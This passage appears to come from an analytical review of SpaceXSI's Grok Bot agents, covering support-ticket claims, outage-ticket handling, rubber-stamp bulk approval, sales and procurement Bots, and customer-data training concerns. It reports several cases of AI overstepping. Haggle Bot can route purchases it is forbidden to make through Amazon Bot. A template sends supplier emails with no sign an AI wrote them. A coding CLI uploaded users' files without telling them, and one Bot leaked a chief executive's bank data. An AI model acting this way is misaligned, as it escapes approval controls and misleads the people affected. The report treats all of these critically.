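SpaceXSI claims a much larger gain. If the same people handled 2.75 times as many tickets, each handled 175% more, almost twelve times the 15% gain in the study. With only a 15% gain, a team of 114 would have needed about 159 new people to keep up. So if the figures are right, the Bot must have resolved a large share of the tickets by itself, because helping people type faster could not have been enough.

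That's possible, because the study used data from 2020 and 2021, when an assistant could suggest a sentence but couldn't look up an account, search a list of bugs or close the ticket. Its average of 15% is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do in 2026. Its method is still better than SpaceXSI's, and its finding about experienced workers shows that speed and quality can move in opposite directions.

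Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a closer match, since it also published impressive figures about its own support. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time employees. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people, came back with the same problem 25% less often, and finished in under two minutes instead of 11.

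Klarna published several measures missing from SpaceXSI's figures, and they looked good. But in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person.

Klarna changed its view of how many customers needed a person and how much that was worth, but it kept the assistant. Later in 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 people, so some accounts go too far in treating the change as proof that the AI failed. Klarna took over a year to change its mind in public, while SpaceXSI reported its own results less than six weeks after the merger.

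The support figures for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, are no easier to check. In August 2026, SpaceXAI said its voice AI was resolving over 15,000 Starlink support and sales calls a day. According to the post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Voice is handling 15,000 Starlink calls a day at production scale* (2026), the AI diagnoses faulty equipment, sends replacements and fulfils more than 3,000 orders a week across calls and chat.

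This is a different product from Grok Bot, but it makes the support claims more believable in one respect. Sending someone a new satellite dish costs money, and a company would soon notice if the AI were sending thousands of them to people who didn't need them. But the post doesn't explain what counts as resolving a call, so it might include calls where the caller hung up in frustration.

xAI's *AI-powered customer support*, an undated marketing page, promises "3x more tickets handled per agent" and a 60% shorter time to first response. It does not identify the customers who achieved this or explain how the results were measured. The September post's figure of 2.75 times is close to the promised 3x, but readers can't tell whether the two figures describe similar results or are just similarly optimistic.

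SpaceXSI has since been a little more careful. In November, Bains and colleagues wrote that Bots let the accounting department take on more work "without increasing headcount at the same rate". Accounting is a different job, but a company planning its own support team would be wiser to budget on that basis than to assume that tickets can almost triple without hiring anyone.

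## Finding and closing support tickets during an outage

In their October post, Bowie and Hopkinson describe how customer complaints about one problem can pile up before an engineering alert goes off or anyone has declared an incident. At first, support staff may not know what is wrong. By the time engineers have fixed the problem, the queue can be very long, and each customer in it needs the right answer.

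SpaceXSI's IncidentWatch Bot looks for a sudden rise in similar tickets and alerts the support team. Once the fault is fixed, a second Bot, IncidentSweep, finds the tickets the fault caused and closes them in a batch after a person approves it. The Support Bot still handles ordinary conversations with customers.

Customers can notice a problem before the company's own alarms go off. Monitoring software usually raises an alert when some measurement crosses a limit, such as the share of requests that fail, so it catches only what engineers thought to measure. Suppose the delay that kept Priya on the Premium plan turns into a complete failure one morning, and nobody who pays for Ultra gets it. The servers still answer every request promptly, but with the wrong plan, so the first sign of trouble could easily be complaints from forty customers.

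### How IncidentWatch finds a spike

IncidentWatch reads the support queue and has to group tickets about the same problem even when customers describe it differently. Priya writes that her app shows Premium. Another customer asks where the meetings feature went, and a third complains that the weekly allowance ran out on Monday. A search for "Premium" would find only Priya's ticket, but a language model can infer that all three customers may be missing the Ultra plan.

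The model can also group tickets that have different causes. A customer whose bank declined the payment will also see Premium, and may write almost the same words as Priya. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk on using AI during incidents, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie (2026) praised AI's ability to read logs but said it still struggles to tell correlation from causation when looking for the root of a fault. Newer models may be better at this, but a ticket often doesn't contain the cause.

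Next, the Bot needs some idea of what counts as a spike. Five complaints about plans in an hour might be alarming on a quiet Sunday and normal on the day a new plan goes on sale, so a sensible rule compares the count with the usual number. It also has to allow for chance. Suppose support gets 50 kinds of complaint, each averaging two tickets an hour, and a Bot checks every kind once an hour. If the tickets arrive independently, the choice of threshold matters a great deal:

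| Tickets in an hour that trigger an alert | False alarms from chance alone | Time to reach the threshold at one ticket every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 63 a day | 25 minutes |
| 8 | About 1.3 a day | 40 minutes |
| 10 | About one every 18 days | 50 minutes |

These numbers are invented and are not IncidentWatch's settings. Real tickets would cause more false alarms because they tend to come in clumps. In a big outage with a ticket every few seconds, any of the three thresholds would work. The choice matters for small faults, where waiting for more certainty could use up most of the head start over the engineers' alarms.

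When IncidentWatch detects a spike, it alerts the support team. This seems like the right team to alert first, because a support worker can open a few of the tickets and check Linear for a known bug before interrupting any engineers. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of one person's time.

Frequent false alarms from IncidentWatch could still make people respond less urgently to real incidents. *When declaring an incident becomes everyone's favorite workaround* (Chapman, 2026) describes this effect at companies where people declare incidents for convenience, for instance to move their own problem up another team's list. People respond less urgently to real emergencies as more of the declared incidents turn out not to be emergencies.

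IncidentWatch could also miss an incident. If a fault affects only six customers, their tickets may never stand out. If it stops people from signing in, and they need to sign in to contact support, the queue might even get shorter. The Support Bot could also hide a fault by giving each customer a plausible answer and closing the ticket, unless IncidentWatch counts closed tickets too.

The post's subheading says that IncidentWatch spots spikes "before internal alerts fire", but its opening says only that customers' reports sometimes come first. The company could measure how often this happens by comparing the time of each IncidentWatch alert with the time of the first engineering alert for the same fault, including incidents where the engineering alert came first.

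### From a fix to a batch of replies

IncidentSweep starts once there is an answer to give customers. For the Ultra plan failure, it would need a description of the fault and its start and end times. It could then search for matching tickets, including those from customers who mentioned only the missing meetings feature.

The next step is to send everyone a reply. It could simply say that a fault had kept some customers on the wrong plan, that engineers had fixed it, and that customers should now restart the app. A reviewer would only need to read this common message once, but any mistake in it would go to everyone. Drafts could also respond to what each person wrote, but the reviewer would then have more to check.

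A support engineer then reviews and approves the batch, and IncidentSweep closes the tickets. As in the first stage of the support rollout, a person approves every change, but one approval can now cover hundreds.

In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs favours giving AI read-only access during an incident, which would prevent it from making such changes. Long argues that any ability to make changes that is powerful enough to be useful is probably also dangerous, and that incidents are confusing enough without having to undo a strange decision made at AI speed.

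IncidentWatch fits that advice well because it reads tickets and raises an alert. IncidentSweep does make changes, but replying to customers after a repair is much less dangerous than altering a server during an outage. The worst mistake is probably telling customers that a problem is fixed when it isn't, which the team can correct with a second message but can't take back.

### September 18

Bowie and Hopkinson report that during an incident on September 18, 2026, in the beta period, IncidentSweep cleared 204 tickets in about 10 minutes, with one support engineer reviewing and approving the batch.

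Before IncidentSweep, the team could either reply to tickets one by one or use a bulk macro, a saved reply that support software sends to many tickets at once. At a minute per ticket, one person would have needed 3 hours and 24 minutes to answer 204 tickets individually. The macro was fast, but according to the post it gave the team much less control over who received the message.

Ten minutes is impressive only compared with replying to tickets one at a time. A macro might well have taken no longer. IncidentSweep's advantage over a macro is that it chooses recipients better, and the evidence for that would be not its speed but the number of people who got the wrong message.

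The saving in wages is also fairly small, about $100 for 3 hours and 24 minutes of work at $30 an hour. Customers gain more. If one person had answered the tickets in order, the average customer would have waited an hour and 42 minutes after the fix to hear about it, and some would have written again. With the batch, they all heard within minutes of one another.

### What one person can check in ten minutes

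The engineer spent at most ten minutes reviewing 204 tickets, or just under three seconds each. A 100-word ticket takes about 24 seconds to read, so reading them all at that length would take over 80 minutes. Unless the engineer had already seen most of the tickets during the incident, the approval can't have been based on reading every one.

It could still have meant something useful. The engineer could check the rule that selected the tickets. If the fault began at 9:10 and the batch includes tickets from 7:00, a person can see that something is wrong without reading any complaints. The engineer could also check the wording of the reply and confirm with a colleague that the repair had worked.

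The natural next step is to check a random sample, which is likely to expose a bad rule but can easily miss a few tickets that don't belong. Say the engineer has six minutes left and reads 15 tickets. If the rule is badly wrong and 40 of the 204 tickets don't belong, there is only about a 3% chance that the sample contains none of them. If just 10 don't belong, that chance is about 46%. Reading 30 tickets would reduce it to about 20% but take another six minutes.

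The engineer would do better to spend some of the time on likely exceptions. In the example of the Ultra plan, these would include the following:

- The customer whose bank declined the payment has the same symptom but a different problem, and will still be on Premium after the repair.
- Someone who reports the wrong plan and also asks for a refund would get an answer to half the ticket, and then the ticket would close.
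- A customer who wrote ten minutes after the repair may have found that it doesn't work for everyone.

If IncidentSweep overlooks the customer who wrote only about the allowance, the engineer won't find that ticket by reading the other 204. To catch such omissions, they would have to check some of the tickets from the same morning that the Bot left out.

For a fault like this one, though, looking up each customer's account to see whether it now shows Ultra is a much better check than reading. The Bot could do all 204 lookups, which a person would find tedious, before asking for approval. If 195 accounts show Ultra and nine don't, the engineer can approve the 195 with some confidence and spend the ten minutes on the nine. This works only where the company can see the result of the repair in its own systems. If the fault made the app crash on certain laptops, support may have to ask customers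 whether the crashes have stopped. In that case, the message should say "This should now be fixed" and support should leave the ticket open for a day or two.

Auto-review can't replace this because it checks whether an action is risky or permitted, and a polite message to a customer whose problem is unrelated to the outage may look safe.

Larger incidents also leave the engineer less time per ticket. With 2,000 tickets and the same ten minutes, the engineer would have 0.3 seconds for each. The largest batches need the most careful review, but they arrive when the most customers are waiting and the engineer is under the most pressure to press the button.

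### How well people approve in bulk

Cigna, an American health insurer, provides a disturbing comparison. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong of ProPublica, describes a system that flagged claims where the treatment didn't match the company's list for the diagnosis. Doctors then signed off on the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures.

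The September 18 batch allowed more than twice as long per case as the medical claim reviews, and far less was at stake. A customer who gets the wrong message can reply, whereas a refused medical claim may leave someone with a bill. But in both processes, software selects the cases and a qualified person approves the whole selection too quickly to read them. That person's signature shows who is responsible but is weak evidence that each case was handled correctly.

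Giving people more time wouldn't entirely solve this, because they are bad at finding rare mistakes. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a tool among other objects in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Searching pictures isn't the same as reading tickets, so the figures won't carry over exactly. But they suggest that if IncidentSweep improves until only two tickets in a batch of 204 are wrong, the reviewer will probably become less likely to notice either of them.

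People also tend to follow a computer's suggestions. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation Bias*, reviewed studies of software that advises people on decisions, mostly in medicine. When they pooled the results, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

Grok Bot's marketing encourages people to check less over time. SpaceXAI's August launch post put the heading "Trust your Bots with more over time" above a remark from Emma in Operations, who used to check on her Bots every 15 minutes and now lets them get on with it. Checking less may be reasonable when a Bot books a meeting room. When it sends a batch of replies, a run of good results is a reason to trust its usual selections, but the next outage may involve a kind of fault it has never sorted before.

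SpaceXSI could measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes by adding a few unrelated tickets to a batch, blocking them from going out, and counting how many the reviewers remove. Airports test their security staff similarly, by showing them pictures of bags with fake weapons inside. If an engineer approves a batch without finding any of its five planted mistakes, the company should stop treating that approval as a safeguard.

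### Three error rates

The figures of 204 tickets and 10 minutes measure IncidentSweep's volume and speed. A buyer would need at least three other numbers to judge whether the two Bots do the job well.

IncidentWatch has two error rates, the share of its alerts that are false and the share of real incidents it misses. The second is harder to measure because a missed incident leaves no alert to count. The company would have to check the engineers' own list of faults to see which ones IncidentWatch had flagged. Either rate is easy to improve by worsening the other, so one alone means little. For example, a Bot that raises an alert every hour will miss almost no incidents, but many of its alerts will be false.

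The important number for IncidentSweep is how many customers it wrongly told that their problem was over. An error rate of 5% in the September 18 batch would mean about ten people. A tired support worker replying to tickets one at a time will also have misread some by the 150th, so the fair comparison is with the error rate of the old methods.

To measure this, the company could pick 50 of the 204 tickets a few days later and have someone who didn't approve the batch check each account. At two minutes a ticket, this would take an hour and 40 minutes, about half the time the batch saved over answering by hand. The check would be well worth doing after the first few incidents, but it wouldn't be necessary after every one.

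## Bots for sales and purchasing at SpaceXSI

Before SpaceXSI's salespeople had shared Bots, they each built their own. Wang and colleagues write that these Bots researched accounts (customers or potential customers), prepared for meetings and tracked deals in progress.

Krista Letz, who sells to large companies, describes one such collection in SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot for GTM* ("go-to-market", the work of selling a product). Her "Chief of Staff" Bot prepares for the day's meetings and calls on the other Bots. One looks for prospects overnight, and another uses the company's code to answer technical questions, sometimes while the customer is still on the call. A separate Bot for each important customer watches webinars and listens to podcasts by the customer's employees. It keeps a file of what it has covered, so its weekly summary contains only new items.

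Letz's favourite skill makes a slide during a customer call. Letz stops the recording five or ten minutes before the end, the Bot uses the transcript to make a slide about what the customer has just said, and the call finishes with that slide.

Letz used to spend hours in the evening on administrative work and now hands much of it to Bots, but Letz is only one user, and a keen one who also sells the product. Letz wrote a guide for colleagues, but anyone who followed it still had to connect the apps, teach the Bots and correct them. Xu (2026) points out in *Giving every team a data scientist with Grok Bot* that a personal Bot is also limited by what its owner knows to teach it. A new salesperson who doesn't know which discounts need approval can't teach a Bot to ask about them.

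The sales team therefore started building Team Bots, each for an existing role in the department. The first three are Account Intel Bot, Quote Bot and Deal Bot.

### One deal, three Bots

Wang and colleagues describe each Bot's job in only one sentence, so the following invented deal shows how the Bots work together. Tom, a salesperson, wants to sell 300 seats to a freight company.

Account Intel Bot helps Tom identify the freight company as a prospect and prepare for the first call. It probably reads much the same sources as Letz's Bots, including Salesforce, email, Slack, call transcripts and the web. Its short briefing for Tom might mention that the company's finance chief complained about invoices on a podcast. Tom decides whether the company is worth pursuing and what to say to it. Cursor's *Grok Bot use cases* also recommends handing over to a person at this point. Its sample sales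 prompt has a Bot research 25 accounts, find up to three contacts at each and draft messages for a person to review.

After the call, Account Intel Bot updates Salesforce. Tom should read the entry, because colleagues and other Bots will rely on it. If the customer said its lawyers would look at the contract in December, but the Bot records that they have agreed to it, the sales forecast will be wrong.

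Quote Bot then prepares a price proposal and an order form with CPQ ("configure, price, quote") software, which typically stores products, prices and discount rules and calculates what an order costs. The Bot needs the number of seats, the length of the contract and any discount. The software can do the arithmetic, but the Bot could still enter 30 seats instead of 300. Tom has to decide what to offer and check the proposal before the customer sees it.

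The freight company likes the price but wants 90 days to pay instead of 30, and the right to leave after six months. Deal Bot helps the Deal Desk, the team that reviews unusual terms like these and approves deals. It would need to compare the request with the standard contract, and could summarize the differences and the terms similar customers got in the past. Someone on the Deal Desk still decides whether this customer is worth the risk of losing it in six months.

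Once the customer signs, the deal moves to the accounting department's Bots. Bains and colleagues describe a Provisioning Bot that checks the contract and sets up the customer's account, and a Billing Bot that verifies the contract details and generates the invoice. Five Bots may have worked on the sale before the freight company pays.

### One correction, or one mistake, for everyone

Experts in each job help maintain the Bot for that job. Presumably, the Deal Desk helps maintain Deal Bot, and the people who know the pricing rules help maintain Quote Bot.

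Suppose 50 salespeople use Quote Bot, and SpaceXSI ends a 15% discount for customers who pay a year in advance. One maintainer updates the bot, and the next quote anyone requests should follow the new rule. Salespeople can also suggest corrections, which need the usual approval.

A mistake spreads just as fast. If the maintainer forgets to remove the discount and each salesperson sends two quotes a week, 60 customers will have the wrong price after three working days. Fixing the Bot corrects later quotes, but the company still has to honour the discount for those 60 customers or disappoint them.

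The later Bots might not catch this. Deal Bot could treat the old discount as a standard term, particularly if it uses the same outdated rules. Billing Bot checks details against the contract, which would also contain the wrong price. A salesperson who knows the new rule would be the last chance to catch the mistake.

Still, a shared mistake is easier to clean up. The company can find every quote Quote Bot has prepared since the rule changed, whereas 50 personal Bots might contain several different mistakes. A maintainer could also test each change by having the Bot redo ten recent quotes and comparing them with the originals.

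Wang and colleagues don't report how much time the three Bots save, how many quotes contain errors or whether the team wins more deals. Rising sales wouldn't show that the Bots helped, because Grok Bot's paying users doubled in a month and the salespeople would probably have sold more anyway. A more useful evaluation would compare the time from a customer's request to an approved quote, and the share of quotes that needed correcting, before and after the team switched to shared Bots.

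### How Haggle Bot looks for savings

SpaceXSI has published more figures about its own purchasing. *Setting Grok Bot loose on procurement*, dated September 4, describes Haggle Bot, which looks for waste in what the company pays its suppliers and helps negotiate better prices.

The company gave the Bot access to Slack, Notion, Google Drive, Gmail, Hex (a data tool) and Ramp (a service for managing company spending). The Bot used information from these to build a record of about 125 active suppliers. It could do research and message colleagues on its own, but it needed a person's approval to spend money, accept terms or message a supplier.

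Software subscriptions were an easy place to start. Haggle Bot asked the IT team who had a seat in each product and when each person had last used it, then compared the answers with what the company was paying for. To find out the company's plans for one supplier, it messaged the owners listed in Ramp and followed each referral until it reached engineers who could decide. People often put off this kind of follow-up, so it's a good job for an agent.

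The company also published the Bot's instructions, with sample settings that other businesses can change. In the sample, the opening offer is 5% to 10% below the buyer's target price, and never more than 25% below the supplier's latest quote. If a supplier quotes $50,000 and the buyer's target is $42,000, the Bot would open between $37,800 and $39,900. Before it drafts the email, it must show a person the plan, including when to walk away and what to do if the supplier refuses, makes a counter-offer or doesn't reply. It must not tell the supplier that the buyer has already decided to renew.

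For one renewal, Haggle Bot advised against options that added seats before the company had shown it needed them. It priced alternatives and drafted a reply, while staff set the minimum quantities, edited the email and approved it. SpaceXSI says people still revise the Bot's emails for tone and for how much they reveal to the supplier. Approval matters here because a careless sentence could give away the company's bargaining position.

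### A Bot that can ask another Bot to buy

Haggle Bot also works on the weekly order of supplies for new employees. Another Bot, Amazon Bot, normally places this order through the company's Amazon account. Haggle Bot checks how quickly the office uses its supplies, compares prices at Amazon, Costco, Uline and Walmart, and drafts an email asking Amazon's representative for discounts. Once the price is settled, it hands the order back to Amazon Bot.

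The published instructions forbid Haggle Bot to buy anything, but it can pass an order to Amazon Bot, which can buy. This may leave a gap in the controls, because the ban protects the company only if a person also has to approve Amazon Bot's purchases. The post says that spending needs approval but doesn't explain who approves this order, or when.

The template that customers can import from the company's Bot Marketplace is stricter. Gartshein's *Haggle Bot* requires approval for every message, including messages to colleagues and drafts sent to other agents. That closes the gap but makes the Bot slower. If it has to ask four people in turn who is responsible for a supplier, its user must approve four messages. Customers who import the template should expect a somewhat less independent Bot than the one SpaceXSI describes.

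Gartshein's template also has the Bot write to suppliers in its user's name, with "no agent fingerprint". A salesperson like Tom may therefore send a customer a proposal from Quote Bot and get a reply from Haggle Bot without knowing that a Bot wrote the reply.

### Savings found and savings obtained

SpaceXSI's post says that Haggle Bot has "identified more than $100,000 in direct savings". TMTPost describes the sum as savings opportunities, which is a more careful description, because an unused seat saves nothing until somebody cancels it. The examples differ in how far the company had got:

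| Example | Saving found | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| 43 seats in one product, unused for 90 days | $14,220 | The Bot sent the names for review and downgrade |
| Unused items in another product | $85,662 a year | The cuts reduced spending immediately |
| One order of tech supplies | $8,486 | The order fell from $14,629 to $6,143 |
| A software renewal | No figure | A person approved the Bot's opening offer |

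The three figures add up to $108,368, so they may account for the whole claim. If so, the total combines a yearly rate, a one-off purchase and a sum with no stated period.

The $85,662 in annual savings is the best-supported figure. The company paid for this product by the month, so it could make the cuts without waiting for a renewal. But the cuts save about $7,140 a month, so the full amount takes a year to accumulate. If the company had made them a month before the post, it would have gained about $15,600 by then from the cuts and the supplies order.

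The $14,220 saving depends on the review, because some of the 43 people may have been on leave or may use the product only at the end of the year. Each seat costs about $331, so if five of them kept their seats, the saving would fall by about $1,650.

The supplies order shows a 58% reduction in cost, but the post doesn't separate the effects of lower prices, smaller quantities and cheaper brands. For example, buying 40% fewer items at prices 30% lower would produce the same result. If the company bought less because it already had enough keyboards in stock, it can't repeat that part of the saving every week. One successful order also doesn't show how much the Bot saves on an average order.

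SpaceXSI doesn't subtract the cost of running Haggle Bot from the savings, or the time employees spent answering its questions and editing its emails. These expenses were probably much smaller than the savings. But a person might have found most of the same waste. If a buyer spent four hours on each of 125 suppliers at $50 an hour, the review would cost $25,000. It would pay for itself even if the company obtained only a third of the $108,368. The strongest argument for the Bot is that nobody at the fast-growing company had got round to this work, and that the Bot can keep doing it as contracts and staff change.

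### What outside customers report

SpaceXAI named three customers in its September announcement: Legora, which makes AI software for lawyers; Supermicro, which makes servers; and ServiceTitan, which makes software for trades such as plumbing. SpaceXAI said that their teams use Grok Bot every day, but it didn't say which jobs their Bots do or give any results.

Under the heading "How customers use Grok Bot", the announcement lists examples from several departments. In marketing, a Bot collects the questions from a webinar and sends them, with draft replies, to the salespeople whose customers attended. The only example with a sum of money is a purchasing Bot that had found "tens of thousands of dollars in savings". This Bot sounds very much like Haggle Bot, which the company described in detail the next day. If it is, the only financial result in the list of customers' uses comes from the company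 that sells Grok Bot.

Individual users, such as VelvetShark and the owner of the 21 Bots, have given more detail than the named companies. TMTPost also mentions a Reddit user in London who helps run a camera rental and production company and is trying to hand more of its work to Grok Bot. These users chose to write about their experience, so they may not be typical. None of them runs a large sales or purchasing department.

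Enterprise customers got their first two weeks free, so a company considering Grok Bot for such a department could ask one of the three named customers which jobs the Bots still do now that the customer pays for them.

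## Whether customers' data reached SpaceX for AI training

A company that lets a Bot work on its quotes and supplier contracts has to trust SpaceXSI with their contents. In October 2026, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that engineers at Cursor had discovered a potential problem with the handling of confidential data while developing Grok Bot, in the weeks before its August launch.

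Only subscribers can read past the article's opening lines, and no other established outlet appears to have reported the investigation's findings. The public record therefore doesn't establish whose data it was, how it may have moved, whether SpaceX trained a model on it, or how the companies responded. The article's topic tags include Verizon, Bosch, Google Drive and the purchasing software company Coupa, but a tag shows only that the article mentions something, not that any of these companies lost data. The existence of an investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing either, since a careful company should look into a concern like this and may find nothing wrong.

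Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit were separate companies until the purchase closed on August 14, so if confidential files reached SpaceX before then, they went to an outside company. In May, xAI's top lawyer, James Burnham, told staff to limit contact with Cursor to what the two companies' technical partnership required, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Warns Staffers to Limit Contact With Cursor Employees* (2026).

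### How data could have moved

Some customers' data could have reached SpaceX with permission. The partnership involved training models together, and in June Semafor expected Cursor's "vast swaths of data" to help SpaceX compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. If a setting called Privacy Mode is off, Cursor may store prompts, code and users' actions and use them to "train our models", according to the policy wording that the tracking site ConductAtlas captured on September 9.

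But permission for Cursor to train on data isn't necessarily permission for SpaceX, whose AI unit was an outside company until August. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, Cursor doesn't share data from accounts created before October 15, 2025 with model providers. A single training dataset could therefore contain both records that Cursor was free to share and records that it wasn't, and someone would have to separate them correctly.

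Data that customers agree to share can also contain secrets, as a recent attack on Cursor showed. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, dated November 13, explains that an attacker obtained a key Cursor had issued to Fireworks, an outside firm that helped it train and run models. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions from storage that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks. Privacy Mode was off in all these sessions, so Cursor had permission to train on them. A few records contained working credentials, which the attacker used to reach some of Cursor's business software, including customer support emails.

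An engineer preparing training data could therefore come across confidential material even if everyone had respected the privacy settings. But Cursor says the attacker got no prompts or code from people who used Privacy Mode and nothing from Grok Bot, which suggests that the company had kept Privacy Mode sessions out of that storage.

### Why a Bot raises the stakes

If Lena, the museum fundraiser, asks a chatbot to improve a paragraph, the chatbot's maker receives that paragraph. If she asks her Bot to draft a grant application, it may read old applications, the museum's budget and a year of emails with donors. It remembers some of what it reads and may look through her inbox when she hasn't asked for anything. The donors never chose to use Grok Bot and probably don't know that it has read their emails.

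Vault hides saved passwords from the model. But according to xAI's *Grok Bot security*, a Bot working in the app's own chats can see the number and security code of a saved payment card.

The greater risk from a login is usually the data it gives access to. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, reported that Grok Bot exposed the bank balances and spending of a chief executive, Shane Mac, to colleagues. The leak was inside one company and did not involve training, but it was possible only because Grok Bot had access to the bank account.

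SpaceXSI also receives some of this material in normal use. The security guide says each request goes either to one of SpaceXSI's own models or to another company's, and xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* says customers can't restrict the choice with a list of approved models. If the museum uses Grok Bot, it therefore can't insist that SpaceXSI never receive its data, and can only rely on promises about what SpaceXSI does with the data afterwards.

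### What Privacy Mode promises

SpaceXAI promises not to train on customer data when Privacy Mode is on. Cursor's servers enforce the setting and default to not training when they can't verify it. For example, if a fault stops a server from looking up the museum's setting, the server should keep Lena's conversation out of training.

This is the right default, since SpaceXSI loses very little by leaving out one conversation. But it helps only when the setting is missing, not when the server reads the wrong setting or an engineer copies the files by another route.

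According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, teams start with Privacy Mode on, and an administrator can stop members from turning it off. Individuals have to turn it on themselves. An individual on the Ultra plan may therefore start with less protection than someone with the cheapest team seat.

On the same help page, Cursor raises the question that customers are most likely to ask, which is whether Privacy Mode prevents xAI from training on Grok Bot data. Its answer is vague. It describes how Privacy Mode works in the code editor and then says only that Grok Bot has "its own data flows".

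In August, the forum user yu-iskw got a much clearer answer after asking, in *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, whether Grok Bot had anything like Privacy Mode. According to the reply, which covered people who use Grok Bot through a Cursor account, Privacy Mode itself applies, and neither Cursor nor any model provider, including xAI, then trains on the data.

The administrator guide, updated in November, is consistent with the forum reply, so the help page is probably badly worded. But the forum reply isn't contractually binding. Teams and Enterprise customers have a data processing agreement with Cursor, while individuals have only the privacy policy. A large customer would benefit from a contract clause that names SpaceXSI and prohibits training on its data.

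Grok Bot stores files and memories even in Privacy Mode, because it can't work without them. Cursor's older Privacy Mode allowed no storage, so it blocks the product altogether. The promise of "zero data retention" applies to the model providers, which agree not to keep prompts or answers. However, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, providers may run software that looks for abuse, and data that triggers it may be stored for an investigation. A security team whose Bot studies malware could plausibly trigger it by accident.

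The purchase also weakened the arrangement in one respect. If an outside provider broke its promise not to keep data, Cursor could switch providers, as it did when it moved all its traffic off Fireworks after the attack. It can hardly drop SpaceXSI, which belongs to Cursor's owner.

Enterprise customers can add their own check, called inference hooks. Before each request reaches a model, Cursor sends it to a security server that the customer runs or uses through a vendor, and that server can refuse it. The museum could use this to stop requests that appear to contain a list of salaries. The feature is still in beta, and by default it records refusals without blocking anything, so an administrator has to turn on blocking.

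### What customers can delete

Enterprise administrators can have Grok Bot delete old data automatically. All three settings are off by default, and smaller teams don't have them.

| What Grok Bot deletes | When | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Unused Bots, with their conversations, memories, skills and routines | After 60 to 365 days without a message | The owner gets an email 30 days before |
| A member's computer and its files | After 30 to 365 days without a message to any of the member's Bots | Not stated in the guide's summary |
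| Messages and attachments | Once they are 30 to 365 days old | None |

The settings work separately, so if the museum deletes messages after 30 days, a fact that Lena's Bot saved from one of them could presumably stay in its memory for as long as she keeps using the Bot.

Enterprise administrators can also delete members' computers, or all of their Grok Bot data, at any time. The separate "Terminate" option only stops a computer and keeps its disk. When a customer leaves, xAI commits to deleting or returning the data within 30 days of a written instruction. The company also makes daily encrypted backups of the system that manages Grok Bot, but its security guide doesn't give a date for deleting old backups.

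An individual who wants Cursor to delete files containing personal data has to write to customer support with the account's email address, the agent's name and a description of the files. The files may be hard to describe, because the person may not know which ones a Bot has made.

### Certificates and distrust

SpaceXSI publicly argues that Grok Bot can be trusted partly because each user has a separate computer and a new Bot has no access to any account. The company also cites two certificates that cover Grok Bot, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management. Schellman, an outside auditor, issued both.

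The certificates are worth having because they mean outsiders have examined how the company manages its risks. But in this kind of audit, auditors don't normally trace where individual customers' files went. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, holds the certificates, so they may not cover the SpaceXSI staff who train Grok.

The strongest reason for distrust comes from another product. In July, SpaceXAI's original Grok Build, a coding tool for the terminal, turned out to be uploading whole collections of users' code. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes a test in which the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the task needed. The company promised to delete everything, but it was unclear how customers could check that it had.

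The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* objected that the uploads included files of passwords and access keys, and that nobody had told developers about the uploads. It said this was reason enough for any sensible company to ban the CLI, and asked why the CLI didn't handle code as Cursor always had. That comparison slightly favours Grok Bot because Cursor's staff developed it, but they now work for the company that made the CLI.

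A leak in November is weaker evidence about training. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026) reports that Claroc found more than 35,000 Grok Build apps that people could open without signing in. SpaceXSI's own data was among what leaked, according to Dent's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (2026), which suggests carelessness rather than a plan to collect customers' secrets. Neither case involved the Cursor app, which takes the Grok Build name on December 7, according to Jungco's *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (2026).

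*SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that SpaceX had also discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train Grok. This shows the company's interest in business data. Discussing a purchase is very different from taking data without permission, but a customer might reasonably wonder how SpaceX would treat an unclear case.

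Some people objected to xAI before The Information's article appeared. "I don’t trust xAI (or Meta) with my data," Tsai wrote in September, while predicting that most people would "throw caution to the wind in order to get results". The same post quotes Dare Obasanjo, who had heard good things about Grok Bot but refused to use it on principle. Obasanjo objected because Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" during a run of antisemitic posts in 2025, so better privacy settings wouldn't resolve the objection.

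Choosing another supplier wouldn't remove the problem entirely. Axios reports that Anthropic began keeping data from users of two of its newest models for 30 days for safety work, although several enterprise customers had agreements that it would keep none.

### What an outside audit would have to check

An auditor would first need a list of every transfer of customer data from Cursor to SpaceX's AI unit since their partnership began in April, including copies that employees made by hand. The storage systems' access logs, if the companies have kept them, would be better evidence than interviews.

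The auditor would then have to compare each record with the customer's privacy setting on the day the customer created the record. The current setting isn't enough, because the customer may have turned Privacy Mode on or off since then. For example, someone who turned it off in September hadn't agreed to training in July.

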